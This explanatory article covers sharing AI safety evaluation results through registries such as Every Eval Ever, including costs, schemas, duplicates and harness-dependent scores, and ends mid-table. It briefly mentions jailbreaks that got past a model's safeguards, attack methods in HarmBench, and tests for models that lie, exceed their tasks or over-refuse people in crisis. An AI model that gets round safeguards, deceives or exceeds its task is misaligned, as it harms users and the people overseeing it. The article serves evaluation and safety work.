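# Reusing AI safety evaluation results through shared registries

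## Evaluation results and what reusing them could save

An AI safety evaluation tests how likely an AI model is to cause harm, or how much harm someone could do with it. Evaluators usually give the model a set of questions or scenarios and score its responses. Developers use the scores to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Governments, researchers and organisations that want to use the model also need to know how it performs, so several parties often test the same model, and each pays for its own test.

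A registry could spare organisations some of the cost of repeating evaluations. It is a searchable collection of evaluation records shared between organisations. Each record contains a result along with who ran the test, on what, how and when. If a registry holds a sound record, a second organisation may be able to rely on it and spend its money on something nobody has tested yet. How often it can safely do so depends first of all on what the test measured.

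### What a safety evaluation measures

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as hacking into a computer system. Tendency tests measure what a model does, such as lying or going beyond its assigned task, when nobody is steering it towards harm. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. Safeguard tests measure how well these work when someone tries to get round them.

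People in the field disagree on how much of this the phrase "safety evaluation" covers. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and treats tests of specific capabilities separately. Its examples include a user who asks how to harm themselves and a user who innocently asks for the right dose of a drug. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) uses the phrase more broadly, to include tests of capability, tests for problematic behaviour and assessments of a company's safety protocols. The broader sense is more useful for registries, since an organisation deciding whether to use a model may need all of these.

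A single round of testing can produce different kinds of results. In November 2024 the US and UK governments published tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones, which are capability results. The testers also tried jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, and obtained answers that the safeguards should have prevented. Neither result provides much evidence about how often the model gives bad advice to someone who asks an ordinary question in good faith, which would take a tendency test to measure.

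An invented example of a tendency test will help with the rest. An evaluator puts 2,000 questions to a model and finds harmful advice in 40 of the answers, a failure rate of 2%. A hospital is thinking of using the model to answer patients' questions and finds the record in a registry. The questions fall into three categories:

| Category | Questions | Harmful answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
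| General | 1,600 | 16 | 1% |
| Medical | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

The overall figure of 2% is low mainly because four-fifths of the questions are general. Self-harm questions make up 5% of the test and 30% of the failures. A hospital that sees only the overall figure can't know this without the breakdown by category or, better, the item-level results, which give the outcome on each question.

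The hospital also needs to know what the evaluator counted as a failure. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, a model could refuse every question about suicide, score well on a test that rewards refusals, and still fail a person in crisis who needed to be pointed towards human help. If the evaluator in the example passed every refusal, the 12% is probably too low for the hospital's purposes. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes another of Anthropic's criticisms of common practice, that single-prompt tests may miss what happens as a conversation develops. All 2,000 questions in the example are single prompts.

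### Three meanings of reuse

"Reusing an evaluation" can mean at least three different things, and the savings and the risks differ a good deal between them.

The hospital could reuse the test by running the 2,000 questions on the model it plans to use, with the same harness (the software that gives a model the test items and scores its answers). This saves the work of designing a test. The hospital would still pay to run the test and check the scoring, but it would get a new result for that exact model.

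A researcher could reanalyse stored results to answer a new question without running the model again. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public registry of evaluation results, gives several examples. One analysis fitted a statistical model to item-level results from three existing tests to estimate how able each AI model is and how difficult each item is. The items in a word-game test were harder on the whole, and more varied in difficulty, than those in a well-known set of science questions, which suggests that the science questions will stop distinguishing between strong models sooner. Another analysis compared published results for AI agents by cost as well as accuracy. It showed that two agent programs reached the same accuracy with the same underlying model, although one was cheaper and faster. In the hospital example, breaking the 2% down by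 category is a small reanalysis of this kind.

The hospital could instead rely on the conclusion, reading the record and judging that the model is safe enough for some purpose without running the test. This saves the most but also carries the most risk, because what the hospital will use differs from what the evaluator tested. The evaluator may have tested only the model, meaning the trained network with its exact weights or version. The hospital will use a system, which is the model plus its instructions, tools, filters and serving software, in a deployment, which has a given purpose and given users. An earlier result carries over when the conclusion drawn from it still holds for the new version, system or deployment. If the conclusion may not hold, the hospital has to retest, in whole or in part.

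Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that each step from a model to a system, and then to several systems acting together, introduces more sources of variance. Still, Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce called evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. An organisation that refuses to rely on others' results must produce its own evidence or go without, as small organisations often will.

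### What duplicate testing costs

The most direct account of the waste is *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article by Avijit Ghosh and colleagues on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It describes a developer paying for a set of tests, an academic group paying again to reproduce part of it, an auditor paying again for the model versions it cares about, and a journalist paying again to spot-check the published ranking. Most of these runs overlap, and hardly any leave item-level results that the next group could use.

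Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of rerunning every evaluation in their registry, which by their estimate holds about 230,000 results, each for one model on one test. They assumed that a test has 1,000 items and that each item takes 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens. (Tokens are short chunks of text, and developers charge for the use of a model by the number of tokens.) One result therefore takes 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. In two of their three scenarios, a second AI model, the "judge", grades the answers, and they added 60% to both token counts to cover it.

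| Scenario | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per result | Cost of 230,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, no judge | $0.10 / $0.40 | $0.018 | about $4,000 |
| Mid-priced model with judge | $3 / $15 | $0.96 | about $221,000 |
| Expensive model with judge | $5 / $25 | $1.60 | $368,000 |

In the middle row, for example, 160,000 input tokens cost $0.48 and 32,000 output tokens cost another $0.48. Batzner and colleagues think the lowest total is unrealistic because evaluators mostly test mid-priced or expensive models.

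The estimate is rough, and they present it as a large underestimate. It leaves out agents, models that write out long reasoning before answering, repeated runs, failed attempts and human labelling. Twenty tokens is also very short, enough for a multiple-choice answer and a few more words. The 60% for the judge rests on unspecified "production observations", and the calculation prices the judge's tokens at the same rate as the tested model's. More importantly, the totals are the price of repeating everything once, which nobody would do. A registry's saving depends on how many of those 230,000 tests somebody would otherwise have run again, and the estimate does not cover that.

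The cost per result is perhaps more useful than the totals. The hospital's test has 2,000 items, twice the assumed number, so repeating it would cost $3.20 under the most expensive assumptions. Advice to a patient takes more than 20 tokens, but even at 500 tokens per answer, the test would cost about $42. The hospital therefore has almost no reason to rely on someone else's record just to save on computing costs.

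The published estimate leaves out expert work, which is probably most of what reuse could save for question-and-answer tests like this one. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists and subject experts design safety tests together and that evaluators check AI graders against human experts. If a clinician took two minutes to read and grade each answer, 2,000 answers would take about 67 hours.

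Running the test becomes expensive too when it involves agents. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Hugging Face gives measured costs for tests of agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, covering nine models and nine tests. That is nearly $500 per model per test, about 500 times the $0.96 in the middle row above. A single run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per agent. That includes $400 a paper for the agent's use of the model and $66 a paper for the AI judge, plus processor rental.

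The difference has several causes. One item in an agent test is a whole task with many turns, and the software typically feeds the earlier turns back into the model at each new one, so the token count climbs quickly. The scaffold also affects the cost. On one web-browsing test, one combination of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. Agents' results also vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence. On a customer-service test, performance could fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

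These figures come from tests of capability in coding, web browsing, science and similar work. Safety tests of agents presumably cost about as much, since they have the same many-turn structure, but this is an inference rather than a measurement. Ghosh and colleagues claim that using each expensive result twice would save more than every technique for shortening tests combined. This is best treated as a plausible guess, because they offer no calculation and some of them have a stake in the claim, as they help to build the registry they recommend.

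Evaluators are short of time as well as money. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release, but got four. A voluntary standard adopted by several evaluation organisations suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. If evaluators could trust existing records for routine questions, they could spend more of their limited time on the rest. Saving that time may be a stronger argument for sharing results than saving money on computing.

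### Early attempts to test once and share

Government testers began sharing results in 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the first version of that model, reports that the UK AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version before release and passed its results to its US counterpart. The post includes a guess that the UK testers had only shallow access to the model, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. If that is right, the results could understate the model's capabilities, and the US institute could not have corrected this by studying them more carefully.

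The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in the autumn. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the US institute, calls the exercise a joint evaluation. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" in parallel, then shared their findings. The technical report from NIST (2024) has separate appendices for the US work on cybersecurity, software development and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, separately assessed the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, so at least three outside bodies examined it. Neither institute used the other's tests in place of its own. Running complementary tests may well have avoided some repetition, though it is hard to say how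 much.

Two details limited what others could do with the results. Anthropic released the model on 22 October and the institutes published their report on 19 November, so early users had no report to rely on for four weeks. The institutes also compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. FedScoop notes that they intended these comparisons only to show how much the upgrade had improved the model's capabilities, so a buyer could not fairly read them as a safety ranking.

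The two governments have since tested safeguards in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, each institute evaluated several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Some of this duplication is worthwhile, because two teams attacking the same safeguard may find different weaknesses.

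A plan announced in February 2025 came much closer to letting developers test a model only once. Scale AI, a company best known for supplying training data, agreed to design evaluations with the US AI Safety Institute and to run them itself. Developers could choose to share their results with a network of safety institutes in ten countries. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. The institute had previously tested models only from large companies, but developers of any size could use the new arrangement. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, slowly and at great expense, and would still struggle to meet demand.

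The design, as announced, had gaps. Sharing was optional, so a developer could share good results and withhold bad ones. The subjects Scale named were mathematics, reasoning and coding, which are capabilities only loosely connected to safety. The announcement also did not commit any institute to accepting a shared result in place of its own test.

Scale promised more details "in the coming weeks", but there seems to be no public report of a model tested under the agreement, and it is unclear whether the parties ended it or let it lapse. The US institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has continued to make agreements directly with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that these allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. CIO Dive names the latest partners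 as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Scale's ownership has also changed. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Scale AI* says that Meta, itself a model developer, bought 49% of the company in June 2025 and that Scale's chief executive left to join Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) still described the company as Meta-backed in May 2026. Any other developer that took up the 2025 offer today would be giving its model to a company in which a competitor has a large stake.

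## How a shared record of results is built

Evaluators publish results in papers, leaderboards, blog posts and log files, each with its own layout. Anyone who wants to rely on a result first has to find it and work out what it means. Every Eval Ever, the registry mentioned above, tries to solve this with a single format. It began in February 2026, according to *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the cross-institutional group behind the registry. The format is a schema, meaning a list of fields with rules on what each may contain and which ones a record must have.

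### From test log to stored record

Suppose the evaluator in the hospital example ran its 2,000 questions on the model using Inspect AI, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Inspect saves a log with the settings, the overall scores and a trace of every question and answer. Batzner and colleagues describe how such a log becomes a record.

The evaluator starts with a converter, a program that copies the log into the fields of the schema. The registry has converters for Inspect and two other widely used harnesses, HELM and lm-eval-harness, and volunteers have written more for particular leaderboards. The Inspect converter copies the test date from the log and replaces a vague model name with an exact version where possible, such as "gpt-4o-mini" with "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". If an AI judge graded the answers and the log includes the judge's name and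 instructions, the converter keeps them. The hospital would want those instructions because they might show whether a refusal counted as a pass.

Conversion can also introduce errors. When the lm-eval-harness converter finds no numerical score for a question, it enters a score of zero and marks the answer incorrect. On a test that scores a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0, an ungraded answer would look harmless to anyone who read only the score.

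A validator then checks the converted file for missing required fields, wrong data types, values outside the permitted list and references to files that aren't there. The evaluator can run these checks before submitting, and a bot can repeat them on the submission. The checks cover only the record's form, so a value mistyped as 0.002 instead of 0.02 would pass.

The evaluator then submits the files as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the registry's contents. One of the project's core maintainers reviews the request and merges it. Nobody reruns the test at this point. The record joins a public dataset on Hugging Face, in a folder named after the test, the developer and the model. Its file name is a random identifier, and any item-level results go into a second file with the same identifier. Maintainers do not overwrite accepted records.

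### What the record contains

The schema has five blocks, covering the source of the result, the model, the configuration, the results and the item-level data. The table shows a short record for the hospital example, using the main fields of version 0.2.2. All its values except the 2,000 questions and the 2% are made up.

| Field | What a later user can learn | Entry in the example | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
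| `schema_version` | Which edition of the schema applies | 0.2.2 | Yes |
| `evaluation_id` | Which run this is | Test name, model name and time of entry | Yes |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | When someone created the record | 5 October 2026 | Yes |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | When the test ran | 14 September 2026 | No |
| `source_metadata` | Who ran the test, and how the result reached the registry | An outside laboratory, from its own log | Yes |
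| `eval_library` | Which harness the evaluator used | Inspect AI, with its version number | Yes |
| `model_info` | Which model it was, and how the evaluator reached it | Model A, version of 1 August 2026, through the developer's online service | Yes, but the route is optional |
| `evaluation_name` | Which test the score belongs to | Patient advice, all questions | Yes |
| `source_data` | Where the questions came from | A private dataset | Yes |
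| `metric_config` | What the number measures | Share of harmful answers, from 0 to 1, lower is better | Yes |
| `score_details` | The score and its uncertainty | 0.02, standard error 0.003 | Yes, but the uncertainty is optional |
| `generation_config` | The settings that produced the answers | Temperature 0, at most 500 tokens per answer | No |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Where to find the item-level results | Link to a file of 2,000 lines | No |

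A record can satisfy the schema without including the test date or identifying the harness. The schema requires the record's creation date but not the date of the test, so a record created in October could describe a test from the previous year. An evaluator must fill in the harness field but may write "unknown".

The source block distinguishes results copied from a paper or leaderboard from those produced by a local run. It also records the evaluator's relationship to the model as developer, independent party or "self", meaning whoever submitted the record. An outside laboratory that submits its own results seems to be both an independent party and "self". The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, which collects contributors' comments on the schema, shows that contributors were still arguing over this field in July 2026. One proposed fix for records from LLM Stats, a service that gathers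 scores from elsewhere, would set the relationship according to who ran each test and list LLM Stats only as the collector. Until the maintainers settle this, the hospital should check the original source before it treats a record as independent evidence.

The model block records how the evaluator accessed the model because the same weights can give different answers on different providers' servers. The configuration block holds settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. If a setting is unknown, the converter marks it as missing rather than assuming a default.

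In the results block, the direction of the score matters most for safety. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. A record can also hold several scores. The laboratory might enter the overall 2% along with the rates for general, medical and self-harm questions (1%, 4% and 12%), but the schema has no way to mark the 2% as a summary of the other three. A program that averaged all four entries would report a meaningless 4.75%. One contributor to the July review said their software has to guess which entries are summaries.

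The item-level file has one line per question. For each of the 12 self-harm questions that the model failed, the hospital could read the question, the answer and the score. If the laboratory used the optional field for labels, the line would also include the label "self-harm", and the hospital could work out the breakdown by category itself. Another optional field contains a code computed from the text of the question and its reference answer, which helps an analyst find the same question in other records even if the numbering differs. The schema lets evaluators record refusals, as well as timeouts, in the field for errors, although refusing may be the right response in a safety test.

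### What a safety user would miss

To rely on a safety result, the hospital would need to know whether the safeguards were on during the test. It would also need the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts) and some idea of how hard the evaluator tried to draw out harmful behaviour or concealed ability. Version 0.2.2 has no top-level field for any of this and does not let evaluators add their own, so they have to put the information in open slots called `additional_details`, in whatever words they choose.

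Safeguards are probably the most serious gap in the required fields. If a filter was blocking some of the model's answers during the test, the 2% describes the model and filter together, and the model without the filter may do worse. A hospital that planned to use another filter, or none, couldn't tell from the required fields that the result might not apply. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* lists details the coalition wants developers to disclose, including the harness, output length, reasoning budget and number of attempts, but it also omits safeguards.

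System prompts are slightly better documented, because some logs contain them. The Inspect converter stores the prompt template and the sequence of steps in the test, and either might include the system prompt. For single questions, however, it builds the input text from the user's messages alone. Other records describe the system prompt setup in prose. For example, AIMS, a Stanford lab that publishes item-level results, notes in its *SimpleSafetyTests* that the stored answers come from runs without a system prompt. A program searching thousands of records for tests with a system prompt could miss such a note.

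Evaluators can put different amounts of effort into tests with the same name. HarmBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, the original evaluation applied 16 attack methods to the requests, while the stored results from HELM's safety leaderboard come from giving the model each request directly. A model could look very safe in the stored results and still comply with harmful requests when attacked. The schema records some signs of effort, such as the tools an agent had and the tokens it used, but it has no field for the attack methods or for how many days a team of experts spent attacking the model.

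*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies that test AI, asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. By that standard, a minimal record in Every Eval Ever contains too little information for safety decisions. Safety evaluators could add what is missing without waiting for a new version of the schema if they agreed on what to put in its open slots. Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, proposes a similar approach for its own tests, with Every Eval Ever as the base and its own details in the slots.

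A new version may take a while. In July, reviewers were still working on version 0.2.2, with 79 comments open and none resolved. In one comment, a reviewer wants a required field for whether the evaluator used an online service or a local copy of the model, with room for any special prompt template. In another, a reviewer asks about systems made of several models, since the schema is designed for one model per record. The hospital's system could easily contain two, one to write answers and one to filter them. According to a reply, support for such systems is planned.

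### The price of accepting almost anything

These gaps exist largely because the designers favoured coverage over completeness. The schema requires so little that a score from an old paper can go in even if the paper gives no settings. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 more commented more loosely. The designers kept a field if at least one existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected other evaluators to be able to report it too. This favours details that people already publish, which may explain why safeguards have no field. It also leaves many records mostly empty. For example, only about 2% of results identify the platform that served the model.

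The designers also chose random identifiers because they wanted to keep every result. They could have computed each identifier from the model, the test and the settings, so that identical runs received the same identifier. They decided against this because no fixed list of settings is sure to identify a run. Two runs may match in everything the evaluators recorded but differ in something they didn't, such as the software on the server. With random identifiers, both results stay visible.

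The drawback is that one test can appear as two. Suppose the laboratory submits its log and a volunteer later copies the same 2% from the laboratory's published report. The validator warns of a likely duplicate if the model, test, measure and evaluator all match, but it doesn't reject the second record. An analyst who mistook the two records for separate tests would count 80 failures in 4,000 answers. The failure rate would still be 2%, but the standard error, which indicates how much the result might vary by chance, would fall from 0.31 to 0.22 percentage points. The hospital would also wrongly believe that an independent test had confirmed the result.

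Duplicates are harder to spot when contributors spell names differently. Among the 25 most frequently tested models, Batzner and colleagues list "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604. They also list Gemini 2.5 Pro twice and count "Human", a baseline for comparison, as a model with 545 results. In July, the maintainers had not yet approved tools for giving each model a single identity. The identifiers have also failed at least once, when the easy and hard versions of one test received the same file name.

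Letting the analyst decide how to handle duplicates makes sense for research, where what counts as the same test depends on the question, but it suits a hospital much less well. Batzner and colleagues plan to supply ready-made rules for finding duplicates, which would help, although someone at the hospital would still have to choose among them.

### What is in the registry

On 4 May 2026 the registry held more than 200,000 results, for 22,235 models and 2,273 tests, from 31 reporting formats. Because of the spelling problem, 22,235 is better read as a count of model names. Many of the tests are variations on popular ones, as IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* points out.

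It is unclear how much the registry has grown since May. IBM Research gives a total of about 230,000 results and the coalition's guide about 229,000, but the tables from May already add up to roughly that. Evaluation Cards, a website the coalition has built on the registry and other sources, shows clearer signs of growth. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* counted 101,955 results and 57 families of tests there in June 2026. A later, undated count in the coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* gives 134,652 results and 93 families. The two pages may count results differently, and the website could have grown without new records reaching the registry.

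Very little of the May total seems to have come from test logs run through a converter, as described above. About 71% came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% from Hugging Face, which runs a public leaderboard. Someone who copies a score from a paper or leaderboard usually has no log to convert, so these records tend to lack both settings and item-level results. A record as full as the one in the hospital example would be rare.

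The coverage is also uneven. Five companies made 23 of the 24 AI systems with the most results, and GPT-4o has 4,443 results. The newest model in the top 25 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The registry therefore has the most results for models that an organisation choosing a model in late 2026 is unlikely to buy.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the safety records. None of the 25 most common tests in the May paper is dedicated to safety, though the two versions of RewardBench include a safety score among several others. These 25 tests account for only about a quarter of all results, so the rest may include many safety records. Evaluation Cards lists AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and 311 tests under aiXamine, a suite for safety and security. But a single test may have two results or two thousand, so these listings don't show how many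 safety records there are. The website has a safety category, and the EvalEval Coalition also labels tests by type of risk, so it could presumably count the safety records easily. For now, a hospital can search for a particular safety test but has no basis for assuming that the registry covers safety well.

### Other designs

OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* describes a registry organised by individual test question. Each entry contains one question and different models' responses to it, with their settings and scores. The registry has more than 225,000 questions and 8 million responses, or about 36 responses per question on average. Its 64 tests include several on safety, such as SALAD-Bench, SafetyBench and Do-Not-Answer. The hospital could therefore gather self-harm questions from several tests and compare models on those alone.

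OpenEval has fields for the system prompt, the judge model and the scoring instructions. Recording the system prompt is an advantage for safety, but the field is blank in the published example, so a reader can't tell whether the model had no system prompt or nobody recorded it. The example also gives the date the item entered the collection but not the date of the test. The larger trade-off is coverage, because a registry that needs the actual answers can't accept a bare score from a paper. OpenEval covers 64 tests, while Every Eval Ever has more than 2,000. For a decision about patients, a few hundred answers that the hospital can read are probably more useful than a long list of scores it can't check.

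Community Evals, which Hugging Face also launched in February 2026, shows results on each model's page, where people go to choose a model. Each score is stored in a small file alongside the model. The file must include the dataset, the task and the score, while the date, notes and a link to the source are optional. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and a badge shows whether the score came from the model's author, came from someone else, or has been independently verified.

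The model's author can also hide results on the model's own page. This seriously weakens Community Evals as a source of safety evidence, because developers have most reason to hide unfavourable results. A copy in Every Eval Ever would remain available, and a converter can now send results from that registry to Community Evals with a link back to the full record. So far the converter handles four tests, all of knowledge, reasoning or mathematics. It also skips any model without a page on Hugging Face, which rules out many commercial models that a hospital might consider.

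The Inspect Evals register lists tests but doesn't store their results. It began in May 2024 as a collection of example tests for the Inspect harness and grew to more than 120. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that keeping all the code in one package became unmanageable, because tests needed conflicting versions of the same software, and thorough quality checks discouraged people from contributing. Since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept the code for new tests in their own repositories and submitted a short file that points to it. They must specify exact versions of any outside material the test uses, but most quality checks only inform users and don't keep a test off the list.

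This kind of register helps people who want to reuse a test and are willing to run it themselves. Based on the cost estimates above, doing so may well be the hospital's best choice for a set of 2,000 short questions. A listing does not guarantee that the test is good, so the hospital would still have to read the quality check results.

A database proposed for EU regulatory sandboxes comes closest to what the hospital needs, because it describes whole systems and the settings they are meant for. In these sandboxes, companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision before putting them on the market. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one by August 2027. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) presents software for these tests, including a shared database of results. Each assessment includes a profile of the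 system's sector, its risk category, its users and the other people it may affect. The database can hold the outcome of a manual check, such as a review of a company's procedures, in the same form as a test score. The final report also lists the tests the parties selected, so the authority can see what they left out.

The software is at an early stage. A language model drafts the system profile from a questionnaire, and users can correct the draft. The developers have seen the model put systems in the wrong sector or leave out groups of people who might be affected. Ten testing tools work with the database so far. Only two of the software's components yet keep logs that reveal whether anyone has altered a result.

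In the one pilot that Buscemi and colleagues report, an Italian startup submitted an assistant that helps companies assess risks to data protection. The testers ran two tests outside the software and imported the results, which the database and the reporting tools handled without modification. They did not try the questionnaire, the full chain of logs or the part of the software that runs tests. The pilot therefore supports the claim that one database can hold quite different kinds of results, but it provides no evidence yet that an authority could use the logs to prove that nobody had changed them.

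## When two stored results can be compared

Suppose the hospital finds a second record in the registry, for the same test but a different model. Model A has a failure rate of 2% and model B has 1.5%. The lower rate is evidence that model B is safer only if the two evaluators asked the same questions in the same way and scored the answers by the same rules. A shared test name doesn't guarantee that. According to IBM Research, it is not uncommon for the results of nominally identical evaluations to differ by as much as 20 percentage points, far more than the half-point difference between models A and B.

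### One model, one test, two scores

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 fields, with one version of the test software and 48.8% with another. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap by running three versions of the software on the same models.

The prompts differed slightly. One version, for example, left out the line naming the subject. The larger difference was in what counted as the model's answer. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The test creators' original software took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability, even if the model would have written some other word. HELM let the model write its answer and marked anything but the correct letter as wrong. The version of lm-eval-harness then in use compared the probabilities of the four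 full answers, letter and text together.

| Model | HELM | lm-eval-harness | Original software |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9% | 34.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 33.3% | 26.2% |

No fixed correction would convert HELM scores into lm-eval-harness scores. Compared with HELM, lm-eval-harness scored LLaMA 65B 15 points lower and GPT-NeoX 20B almost 8 points higher. It also ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 65B, the reverse of HELM's order, so someone choosing between those two models would have picked a different one.

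Volunteers later changed lm-eval-harness to match the original software, so identifying the method requires the harness's version as well as its name. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that HELM also changed, moving away from the approach of an earlier edition.

Scores can also differ because evaluators divide the same quantity by different things. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error over the text and N is the text's length. Batzner and colleagues compared two common programs, one that measures N in tokens and one that measures it in words. With the same L, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. The second figure is higher because some words take several tokens, so N is smaller when measured in words.

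Engineers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. An engineer who measured perplexity per token for the original and per word for the compressed copy would see a rise of 61% even if compression had changed nothing. The size of the error depends on how each model splits words into tokens. For another model, OPT-6.7B, perplexity rises only 13%, from 10.86 to 12.29.

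Failure rates have the same weakness. If model A refused 400 of the 2,000 questions, its 40 harmful answers would be 2% of the questions but 2.5% of the answers it gave. Model B's 1.5% could be a percentage of either.

The gap can be wider still when a model acts over many steps. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, its organiser, ARC Prize, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Managing memory this way is closer to what a scaffold does, although ARC Prize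 calls both programs harnesses.

The better result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort on the Standard harness. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares the official harness with OpenAI's own, which retains GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condenses its conversations.

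Many news reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, acknowledges making this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about 8 times Sol's score rather than 13. Both of Astra's scores are valid. Someone comparing models from different developers needs the 62.7%, while someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features would probably learn more from the 99.9%.

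### Giving each score an identity

The Evaluation Cards website tries to catch such mismatches automatically. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, explain how it does this.

The software must first recognise when two records concern the same model and test. It looks up each name in a table of known spellings. If it finds no exact match, it tries again ignoring capitals and punctuation, then strips a short list of endings, such as those that mark compressed copies of a model. This should unite the two spellings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Every Eval Ever. The software files a dated version such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" under GPT-4o but keeps the date as a label so that users can still tell versions apart. If it can't match a name, it keeps the original spelling and flags it for human review.

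The team checked the matching by hand on a sample of 200 names of each type. The software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of tests. The true rates on new data are probably lower, because the team had refined its rules on the same collection. The figure for tests is the most worrying, because merging two different tests makes their scores seem to conflict, and splitting one test in two hides the fact that two organisations have both reported it.

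Each score then gets a place in a five-level hierarchy. The table shows a published GPT-5 score of 99.4%, which might otherwise be labeled only "MATH", and how the hospital's 12% for self-harm questions might fit.

| Level | Meaning | GPT-5's 99.4% | The hospital's 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related tests | MATH | Patient safety |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several tests | Artificial Analysis | None |
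| Benchmark | One test, with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 | Patient advice |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced mathematics | Self-harm |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy | Share of harmful answers |

The hierarchy keeps a program from comparing model A's 12% on self-harm questions with model B's 1.5% on the whole test. The software also labels averages as summaries and leaves them out of wider averages, which the schema of Every Eval Ever can't do. But the harness is not one of the five levels, so two MMLU scores from different harnesses could match on every level, and a later check has to separate them.

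### Four signals and their limits

Evaluation Cards computes four signals from the records.

| Signal | Rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
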